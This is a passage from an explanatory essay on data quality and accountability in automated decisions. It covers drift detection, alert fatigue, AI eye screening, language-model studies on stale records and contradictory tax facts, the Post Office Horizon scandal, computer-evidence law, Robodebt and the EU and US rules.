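Comparing databases also depends on matching records correctly. In Murshed's tests, a program that matched full names and overwrote old statements was right 97% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", its accuracy fell to 17%. A program that also matched similar spellings reached 71%. A military list and a list of schools could fail to match in the same way if the same building had a different name in each.

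*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 warnings that a prescribed drug might cause an allergic reaction, all given by an Alabama hospital's software in 2023. The researchers compared the warnings with records of the drugs that staff had given. In 52% of cases, the patient had received the same drug after someone recorded the allergy. Only 9.7% of the warnings were about the exact drug on the allergy list, and the rest were about related drugs.

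The comparison casts doubt on many of the warnings, but as with the two vanes on the 737 MAX, a disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong. A patient who received a drug may not have tolerated it. The researchers presumed tolerance and suggested that the hospital could suppress 52–70% of the warnings. It would be sensible to check first for reactions after those earlier doses.

### Shifts across many records

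Shift detection compares recent data with a reference batch. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

The software divides the values into bands, where rᵢ is the share of reference values in band i and pᵢ is the share of recent values. Suppose a ward starts entering a fifth of its weights in pounds. All its patients weigh more than 41 kg, so every entry in pounds appears to be over 90 kg.

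| Recorded weight | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 kg | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| 60–90 kg | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Over 90 kg | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.094 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

A common alarm threshold is 0.2, so this fault would not trigger an alarm even though a fifth of the entries were wrong. Narrower bands would make the fault more obvious, because a 70 kg patient would appear to weigh 154 kg, and few patients weigh that much. But narrower bands need more data. Even with no real shift, chance differences give an average index of about (number of bands − 1)/(number of recent records). With ten bands and 50 records, that is 9/50 = 0.18, which is close to the threshold.

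Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data that had not shifted. PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 records, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size, and detected strong shifts on up to 90% of days. A third detector also gave few false alarms but detected almost no real shifts, so a low false alarm rate alone is a poor reason to choose a detector. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but also detect fewer real shifts, although the paper's detailed false alarm counts are the same with and without the stricter thresholds.

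Waiting for more records delays a warning. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger batches of images generally improved detection, but the software had to wait for each batch to fill. Papastergios (2025), in *Stream DAQ*, describes a related problem with New York taxi data. A nightly check finds a burst of false fares hours after dispatchers have used them, and a running average of all fares may miss it. If 50 false fares of $99 follow 10,000 genuine ones averaging $8, the running average rises only to $8.45, while the average of the last 100 fares is $53.50.

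A single stale record barely affects any of these measures. If one building in a list of 1,000 sites becomes a school and nobody updates its entry, the list's distribution stays the same.

### Provenance links that nobody follows

Provenance records can show that an input's source has been replaced, but only if someone checks them. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models six short notes about past business decisions, each linked to the record behind it. The models could open two of the records before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut. One note warned against repeating a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. A model that followed the note's link would have seen both the original record and the newer one.

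The models followed the outdated warning in 77% of cases in the main run and 75% in each of two others. The link to the critical record was correct throughout, but the models rarely opened it. In the main run, all 32 decisions made after a model chose to open the record agreed with the newer information. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to open the record, the number of decisions that agreed with the newer information rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

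An ordinary user wouldn't know which record mattered, as Nakayashiki did. But in another test, a one-sentence rule worked as well as opening the critical record for the models. The rule told models to first check any notes that limited an option they were considering, and it raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 percentage points. The test suited the rule because the outdated note limited the most tempting option. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note barely changed which notes the models checked.

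### Declining to recommend

In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six language models US tax cases with missing or contradictory facts, and allowed them to decline to answer. The four models that were accurate on cases without these flaws generally declined when a necessary fact was missing. But they declined at most 15% of the contradictory cases, and in 63–76% of them gave the answer that was correct before the contradiction was added. For example, one case stated both that a couple filed jointly and that they filed separately, and a model still returned the original answer of $6,621.

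When asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. A program can run this check separately and withhold the answer if it finds a conflict. Doing so lowered accuracy on sound cases by up to about 5 percentage points. If 20 of 1,000 cases were contradictory, the check would stop about 16 of them but could also withhold up to 49 correct answers. The check can't detect a false statement that fits everything else in the case. Because the same model checks the facts and calculates the tax, it may also make the same mistake in both.

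When an automatic check rejects an input, someone has to do more work. An AI made by Google has screened more than 600,000 people in India for eye damage caused by diabetes. If it rejects a photograph as too poor to grade, the patient is referred to a specialist. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a sample of 4,537 patients, the AI rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while specialists judged 13.1% ungradable. For patients over 60 the AI's rate was 32.5%, so many more of them had to see a specialist. But all the patients with severe disease were referred.

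Another system had the opposite fault of declining too few eyes. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The AI declined only four eyes, none of them with a cataract. It also detected only 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, though poor photographs may not have been the reason. A system that rarely declines is more convenient, but it may grade photographs that are too poor to show the disease.

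### What 108 flags cost

Suppose 68 of the 1,000 entries in an organisation's list of sites are stale. A check finds 90% of the stale entries and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | 61 | 7 |
| Good | 47 | 885 |

Of the 108 flags, 61 correctly identify stale records. Staff need 15 minutes to review each flag, so all 108 take 27 hours, or about 27 minutes for each stale record found. Reviewing the whole list would take 250 hours. The check is a good use of time, although it misses seven stale records.

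The result depends heavily on how many records are stale. If only one of the 1,000 records were stale, the same check would still produce about 50 false flags, and staff would spend around 14 hours for each stale record they found. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes this as a basic obstacle in computer security, where real attacks are so rare that even accurate detectors give mostly false alerts.

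People who see many false alerts reasonably expect the next one to be false, and they can start responding out of habit instead of considering each alert on its merits. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The findings were partly self-reported and don't prove that the number of alerts caused the difference.

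At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the allergy warnings. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions that an override may be a justified response to a poor alert, and many of these probably were. But prescribers overrode 98.5% of the warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions, so the recorded severity seems to have made little difference.

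People under time pressure may not act on an alert even when it is accurate. Someone who has ten minutes to decide can't complete a 15-minute check. Ignoring the alert also saves time immediately, while any harm comes later and may never be traced to that choice. Commanders reportedly set aside alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike so they could move faster.

If staff can't review every flag, they should start with the ones that matter most. In eight hours they could review 32 of the 108 flags, and if they picked them at random they would find about 18 of the stale records. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of ranking security alerts so that analysts could work from the top until their time ran out. Ranking by severity alone put a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one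 72% of the time. Adding other signs, such as whether several kinds of alert had occurred on the same machine, raised this to 92%.

That ranking shows which alerts are likely to be true, but not how much harm each could do. Some organisations also give alerts on critical machines a higher score, which Uetz and colleagues left out of their tests because such scores are largely subjective. For a list of records, a reasonable order is by

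chance that the record is wrong × harm if it is wrong / time needed to check it

A flagged entry for a depot in the desert might be 80% likely to be stale, with a harm score of 1 if it is stale and someone acts on it. A flagged entry for a building in a town might be only 20% likely to be stale, but with a harm score of 50. The expected harms are 0.8 and 10, so staff should check the building's entry first if both checks take equally long. The harm scores are rough judgements, but leaving them out treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

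Some unflagged records may deserve attention before flagged ones. In the list of 1,000, a flagged record has a 57% chance of being stale and an unflagged one about 0.8%. Staff should check an unflagged building in a town before a flagged remote depot if a mistake about the building would do more than 75 times as much harm.

### Checks that draw on the same source

All these figures hold only if the check uses evidence independent of the list. A check that compares the list of 1,000 sites with a database copied from it will find no differences, so it will flag none of the 68 stale entries. Maven's new re-review function has the same limitation if it reads only documents as old as the entry it is reviewing.

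Comparing the list with a copy can do harm by making the data seem verified. A record that passes the earlier check has about a 0.8% chance of being stale, down from 6.8%, but a record that matches the copy still has a 6.8% chance. Staff who think the copy is independent will therefore underestimate the chance that a record is stale by a factor of about nine.

*Documented dietitian consultation in hospitalized underweight adults* gives a small example from one hospital's records. In every record, the body mass index exactly matched the recorded weight and height, so a check that recalculated it would have found no errors. But ten records listed adult weights below 25 kg, and three had an identical weight and height, which suggests that someone had copied them between records. The lowest index was 8.3, far below any plausible measurement. A range rule could have caught that value, but correcting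 it would have required measuring the patient's weight and height.

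## Computer records as proof, and who answers for the data

When a computer record shows money missing, the person accused of stealing it often cannot check the record, because the accuser may hold the only other evidence. Public bodies in Britain and Australia used computer calculations this way against many people who had done nothing wrong.

### False shortfalls at the Post Office

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches in 1999. Most branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people who often kept a shop on the same premises. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster counted the money, and any difference was a shortfall or a surplus:

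shortfall = cash according to Horizon − cash counted

Subtracting the cash counted from the cash Horizon has recorded gives the same shortfall whether £24,000 has left the till or Horizon has added £24,000 that never existed. In October 2015, a sub-postmaster moved £8,000 to a smaller branch served from Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen failed to clear, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. It showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu later traced 112 occurrences of the same fault at 88 branches, going back to 2010.

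Sub-postmasters could see the wrong total but rarely what had caused it. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs, and the Post Office decided when to ask for them. In December 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The judge identified 29 bugs, errors or defects.

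A false shortfall could become a conviction in four steps:

1. The sub-postmaster had to accept Horizon's figure before starting the next accounting period. She could pay the difference, agree to pay it later, or declare cash that she did not have.
2. Auditors counted the cash and compared it with Horizon. The count was real evidence, but the figure they compared it with came from the system in dispute.
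3. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, charged her with theft or false accounting. If she had declared missing cash as present, she had signed a false statement, and many people pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison.
4. The court heard that Horizon was reliable and that she could not point to a fault.

Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Many more sub-postmasters covered the supposed shortfalls with their own money, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, and some people lost their savings without a trial.

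Horizon probably handled the great majority of transactions correctly, which made the defence harder to believe. Suppose that in one year staff steal from 10 of 10,000 branches, and the software creates a large false shortfall at 20 others. Horizon is right about 99.8% of branches, but two-thirds of the 30 shortfalls are false, and investigators look only at those 30 branches. The system's general reliability is therefore very little help in judging whether a particular sub-postmaster is a thief. Investigators need to compare how often theft causes a shortfall with how often the software does, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu could have worked out the second number.

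Parliament eventually stopped relying on case-by-case review and overturned around 900 convictions together in an Act of May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* recounts. The Act may have cleared a few people who did steal, but after so many years there was often no reliable way to identify them.

### A computer presumed to be working

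Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The presumption is rebuttable, so if the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on the record has to prove that it worked. In principle, the defence needs only a reason to doubt the software, but a defendant will have difficulty finding one if the other side holds the error logs.

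The earlier rule was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out. A court could not admit a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless someone showed two things:

- there were no reasonable grounds to think it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer;
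- the computer was operating properly, or any fault was not one that affected the document.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It thought the section served "no useful purpose", and expected courts to rely instead on an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments are in working order. Mason argues in *Evidence from computers* that the repeal in practice reversed the burden of proof. Mason, a barrister, represented a bank customer in 2009 who disputed £2,100 of cash-machine withdrawals. The judge agreed that one should be wary of taking the presumption at face value, but still ruled against the customer.

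Section 69 was a weaker safeguard than some of its defenders suggest. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective with no technical training could give the necessary evidence that a shop's tills were working. If a witness can satisfy the test by saying that the computer seemed to work, the test will not detect a hidden fault. The Post Office also obtained convictions while the section was in force. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, and a court convicted one of its users, Patricia Owen, in 1998. Her family is trying to clear her name, and Computer Weekly reported in May 2026 that the Post Office would contest her appeal and two others about pre-Horizon systems.

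Both rules also concern only the computer's operation, so a program is still "operating properly" when it multiplies a weight entered in the wrong units or retrieves an outdated record.

### Whether people notice computer errors

The Law Commission based its argument partly on the claim that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from someone entering wrong data. If so, requiring proof in every case would waste time, because the people using the computer would already know about the rare fault.

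The argument that computer errors are obvious was persuasive because program crashes are easy to see, but it relies on a biased sample, since people can count only the errors they notice. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 90 stop the program and 10 produce a plausible wrong figure. An experienced user knows about the 90 and may honestly testify that, in her experience, errors are obvious, but a disputed prosecution is far more likely to involve one of the other 10.

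Mason quotes a small example from James Christie, a software specialist who bought a fish supper in Girvan, Scotland, in 2022. His bank statement listed the purchase at a similarly named café in Devon, 450 miles away. The entry had a valid name, place and amount. Christie caught the mistake because he knew where he had eaten. A jury deciding whether he had been in Devon would have had only the statement and his word.

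Courts have had similar problems with their own records. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations about a software bug in the courts service of England and Wales that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost. Such losses are hard for a judge to notice if she never saw the missing documents.

The second half of the Law Commission's claim, about wrong data, is more accurate than the first, because many errors do start with the inputs. But a defendant may be no better able to detect those errors than others.

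It is less clear how far the presumption caused the Horizon convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, from the journalist's site Post Office Scandal, is sympathetic to reform but notes that nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any sub-postmaster's case. The Ministry of Justice's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no rule about computers would stop someone from misleading a court.

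The first point is weaker than it looks, because lawyers rarely need to cite a rule that everyone takes for granted. The second is correct but incomplete. If prosecutors had been required to produce Horizon's error logs at the start, they would have had to disclose the faults or knowingly conceal them, and defendants would not have needed to guess what to ask for. Non-disclosure was probably the larger cause, and the presumption a contributing one.

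### Reform since January 2025

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It proposed that any reform cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, automated fraud detection, and reports compiled from hospital staff's handheld devices. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures, including text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and data extracted from phones.

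This sensibly avoids requiring an expert witness for a text message, but the boundary is not very clear. A breathalyser calculates its reading from sensor data, much as Horizon calculated a balance from transactions. A better reason for leaving breathalysers out would be that other rules already require them to be tested and calibrated.

Some respondents wanted options beyond the old rule and the present one. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, called both outdated because police and courts increasingly use systems whose outputs are probabilities. Such a system can work as designed and still get one case in ten wrong. The court therefore needs to know how often the system is wrong in cases like the one before it, which it can't learn by asking whether the system was "operating correctly".

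Members of the House of Lords tried to force a decision by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, with support from several peers who had campaigned on Horizon (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, would not promise anything, so Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and returned with a redrafted one on 10 March. By then, Lord Arbuthnot had met the minister and had the impression that she intended to leave the presumption in place and act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases.

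New rules could help considerably, for example by requiring early disclosure of known faults. Baroness Kidron nevertheless called the plan a "quick fix" and, according to Parallel Parliament, asked how a person could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A procedural rule that did not solve this problem would leave defendants in roughly the same position as the sub-postmasters.

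The government that opened the call for evidence has since left office. On its page, the Ministry of Justice still promises a summary of the responses "in due course", more than a year and a half after the deadline. The presumption has apparently not changed.

The public inquiry into Horizon, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. The volume covered the human impact and compensation, and found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the affair. LBC reported in June 2026 that the inquiry was continuing. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard, last updated in October, that tracks the inquiry's recommendations. That month the government announced an independent investigation into the software that preceded Horizon, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science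 and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### Robodebt

Horizon produced false figures because of software faults, but Australia's Robodebt scheme produced them from accurate income figures with software that worked as intended.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office held employers' reports of earnings over a longer period, often the whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those reports with its own fortnightly income data. Where the two seemed not to match, it could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

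Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, and the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose she claims benefits only while out of work, that the full benefit is A$600, and that it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (The benefit rates are invented to keep the sums simple.)

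| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | None | A$600 |
| Entitlement calculated from the average | – | A$150 |
| False overpayment | – | A$450 |

Averaging reduces her entitlement by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight, so over 13 fortnights the department would demand 13 × 450 = A$5,850. She owes nothing, because she correctly reported an income of zero while she was out of work.

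The method can go wrong even for someone who was in the benefit system all year. With the same earnings, her correct benefit would be nothing in the first 13 fortnights and A$600 in each of the others, or A$7,800 in total. Averaging would give 26 × 150 = A$3,900 and create a false debt of A$3,900. The errors don't cancel because her benefit cannot fall below zero in the fortnights when she earned more. Averaging is safe only if income was fairly steady, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits.

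Averaging was unfair, and it was also a poor way to catch people who had cheated, because it can understate real debts. If the same person had claimed A$600 a fortnight while working and reported no earnings, she would owe 13 × A$600 = A$7,800, but averaging would show only A$5,850 for those 13 fortnights.

Comparing tax and benefit records was not new, and it was a reasonable way to choose cases for investigation. Previously, staff had often followed up a mismatch by obtaining payroll records, which the department had legal powers to demand from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients were sent a letter and had to confirm or correct the income figures online. If they did not respond, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, the department could calculate a debt from the average. It went from starting about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week.

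This moved the burden of disproof to the claimant. The department had used a mismatch as a reason to look for evidence, but now it treated the mismatch as evidence and a failure to reply as enough to establish the debt. A failure to reply is weak evidence that someone owes money. Suppose 40% of people who owe money fail to answer, and 30% of those who owe nothing also fail to, because they have moved, are ill or no longer have the payslips. A missing reply then multiplies the odds of a real debt by only 40/30, or about 1.3.

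Some people appealed successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants were unlikely to hear of them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

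The judge who approved a later settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the Robodebt scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would probably not comply with the law, but the proposal went to cabinet without that warning. The commission's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to audit such systems, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine.

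Section 69 would have been little help against Robodebt, even if it had applied to Australian benefit agencies. Nobody had misused the computer, it was operating properly, and the tax office's annual figure was correct for its original purpose. A useful rule would have required the department to show that an annual total could support a decision about one fortnight, which the total plainly could not do.

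### Current duties on data and oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties over data between the "provider", usually the company that supplies an AI system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
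|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Provider | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26, use | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and ensure that input data under the deployer's control are relevant and sufficiently representative |

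None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 10 covers the data that developers use to build and test a system, so it would not cover a weight that a nurse enters wrongly two years later. Article 26 does cover live inputs, but "relevant and sufficiently representative" is an odd standard for a single record. A patient's weight is relevant even if it is wrong, and one person's address can't be representative. The article doesn't mention the accuracy or age of the data. It also applies only as far as the deployer controls the data, so an agency that draws on another agency's database may be able to argue that none of its own staff were responsible for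 the entry.

Article 14 and the oversight part of Article 26 cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they don't guarantee her enough time or evidence from outside the system. The experiments on automation bias suggest that without these, being aware of the problem doesn't help much.

The Act would probably not have applied to Horizon or Robodebt. It excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which describes both Horizon's accounting ledger and Robodebt's division by 26. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as Maven's targeting software.

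The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law in force since 2018, fills part of the gap. It applies whether or not the software counts as AI. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are wrong for the purpose they are used for. Tying accuracy to purpose is especially useful because an annual income figure can be correct for the year but misstate what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

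American law leaves more to the clinician. Under a 2016 statute, decision-support software falls outside the FDA's rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines;
- it supports a health professional, who makes the decision;
- it lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

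The FDA's January 2026 guidance is somewhat more permissive than the 2022 version. The agency no longer intends to enforce its device rules just because software offers one recommendation instead of several, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. It still treats time-critical software differently, since a clinician in an emergency may have no chance to review anything.

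The fourth condition depends heavily on what "basis" means. The nurses who verified the alteplase dose had its basis in front of them, including the wrong weight. If software falls outside the device rules, the FDA doesn't review it before sale, and each hospital remains responsible for the accuracy of its own scales.

### Who should answer for an error

Four parties usually have some control over whether a recommendation is based on good data. They include the operator, which is the organisation that runs the system for its own work, and the decision-maker, which is the person or body that acts on the recommendation.

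| Party | What it is best placed to check | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Whether a record is true and current | Post Office | Tax office |
| Software supplier | Whether the program calculates correctly, and which inputs it needs | Fujitsu | Mostly the Department of Human Services itself |
| Operator | Whether these data suit this decision | Post Office | Department of Human Services |
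| Decision-maker | Whether other evidence in the case contradicts the result | Prosecutors, then judges and juries | Often nobody before the debt notice went out |

Holding the final decision-maker responsible is simple, and it gives her a reason to be careful. But she often has the least access to the inputs. A juror in a Horizon trial could not inspect Fujitsu's logs, and a nurse cannot audit a pharmacy's database. If she takes the blame for errors she could not have found, the people who could have found them have less reason to try.

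A supplier knows its software much better than its customers do, so it is the natural party to answer for a defect like the one at Dalmellington. But it is poorly placed to know that a building has become a school or that a claimant lost her job in January. To that extent, Palantir's position that it is not responsible for the quality of the military's data is reasonable, but a supplier can still be required to state plainly what its product does not check.

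The data owner can usually correct a record most easily, since it knows where the record came from, but it may not know what others are using the record for. The Australian tax office kept annual totals because it taxed people annually, so it was not an error that they were annual. The department chose to use them for fortnightly benefits, so the operator has to be responsible for whether the data are fit for their use.

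Sharing liability equally can result in nobody checking the data. Suppose a £40 check would prevent an expected loss of £100. A party that bears the entire loss will pay for the check. If four parties each bear a quarter, any one of them would spend £40 to save itself £25, so none will do it unless they agree to split the bill. A similar failure can occur without any formal sharing, when each party assumes that another is checking. It is better to name one party in the contract for each check and have that party record when it last made the check.

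The person harmed should not have to work out which of the four was at fault. A practical arrangement is for the organisation that acted against her to compensate her first, then recover the money from the supplier or data owner if one of them caused the error. That organisation chose to rely on the system, has the contracts, and can usually find the evidence. Britain has in effect compensated people first in the Horizon case. By the end of September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, while LBC reported in June that Fujitsu had still not given the amount or timing of its contribution. It would be much easier to agree on how the money will be recovered before anything goes wrong.

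Clear responsibility does not guarantee that the data will be checked, though. The Post Office was data owner, operator, alleged victim and prosecutor, so there was little doubt about who should have checked. But it had strong reasons not to, because each fault it admitted would have cast doubt on earlier convictions. In such a case, someone outside the organisation needs the right to see the records.

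### Whether demanding proof would halt courts and agencies

Governments have resisted changing the presumption mainly because computers are so widely used. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Kidron quotes almost the same answer from a Conservative minister and a Labour minister, given eight months apart. Both said a change would cause delays because nearly every case involves computer evidence. She replies that evidence so common should not be above the law.

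The ministers have a point in objecting to a rule that required full proof every time. Large programs always contain some faults, so nobody can prove that one has none. A defendant in a drink-driving case could insist on an expert review of the breathalyser's code just to delay the trial. American rule-makers have met similar objections. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a proposed federal rule that would hold machine output to the standard for expert witnesses when no expert presents it. Critics said it could cover routine location data and camera footage, and that the cost of experts would favour richer parties. In June 2026 the responsible committee sent it back for more work.

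The American draft would exempt simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it could miss errors like that of the emergency department scale that read 10 kg too low.

Most reformers are asking for less than proof that every computer works. In an earlier debate, on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, Lord Clement-Jones said in remarks carried by Parallel Parliament that an amendment had been revised to address the computer evidence presented instead of the reliability of computers themselves. Mason and other lawyers and computer scientists have proposed a two-stage process. The party relying on software would first disclose documents that a competent organisation should already have, such as audit reports and lists of known errors and recent changes. It would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence only if those documents gave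 cause for concern.

Some invented figures show how much difference this could make. Suppose 100,000 cases a year involve computer records, and full proof takes 100 hours.

| Approach | Cases | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof in every case | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Basic disclosure where software generated the evidence | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Full proof where the disclosure raises a real doubt | 300 | 100 | 30,000 |

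The two stages together take 50,000 hours, or 0.5% of the work of proving everything. The real saving could be larger, because one system often supplies evidence in many cases. The Post Office could have compiled a list of Horizon's known errors once and kept it up to date for all its prosecutions. In each case, it would then have needed to add the logs for that branch, since a generally reliable system can still be wrong about one branch.

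Ontario has proposed a targeted rule of this kind for civil cases. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), a party that offers AI-generated evidence would have to disclose the system used, how it was trained and the prompts. If the other side challenged the evidence's authenticity, the party offering it would have to show that its value as proof outweighed the risk of prejudice. The final text was still unpublished in mid-November. Because the proposal covers only AI, it would not have applied to an accounting program like Horizon. The British plan to cover all software-generated evidence is better for such programs.

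Agencies can't hold a hearing over every calculation, but they can test a rule before applying it to hundreds of thousands of people. The Australian department could have drawn 300 averaged debts at random and used its powers to get the payslips from employers. If none of the 300 had been wrong, it could have been fairly confident that the error rate was below about 1%, because at that rate a sample with no errors would occur only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At two hours per case, the test would have taken 600 hours. Averaging is so crude that the first few dozen cases would probably have revealed enough errors to stop its use.

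Even a good result would not have proved that any one person owed money. The department needed that person's income for the fortnights concerned to prove a debt, and it could have dropped the claim where it could not get those figures at a reasonable cost. Some real debts would have gone uncollected, but an agency already accepts such losses when it decides that a small debt is not worth pursuing.
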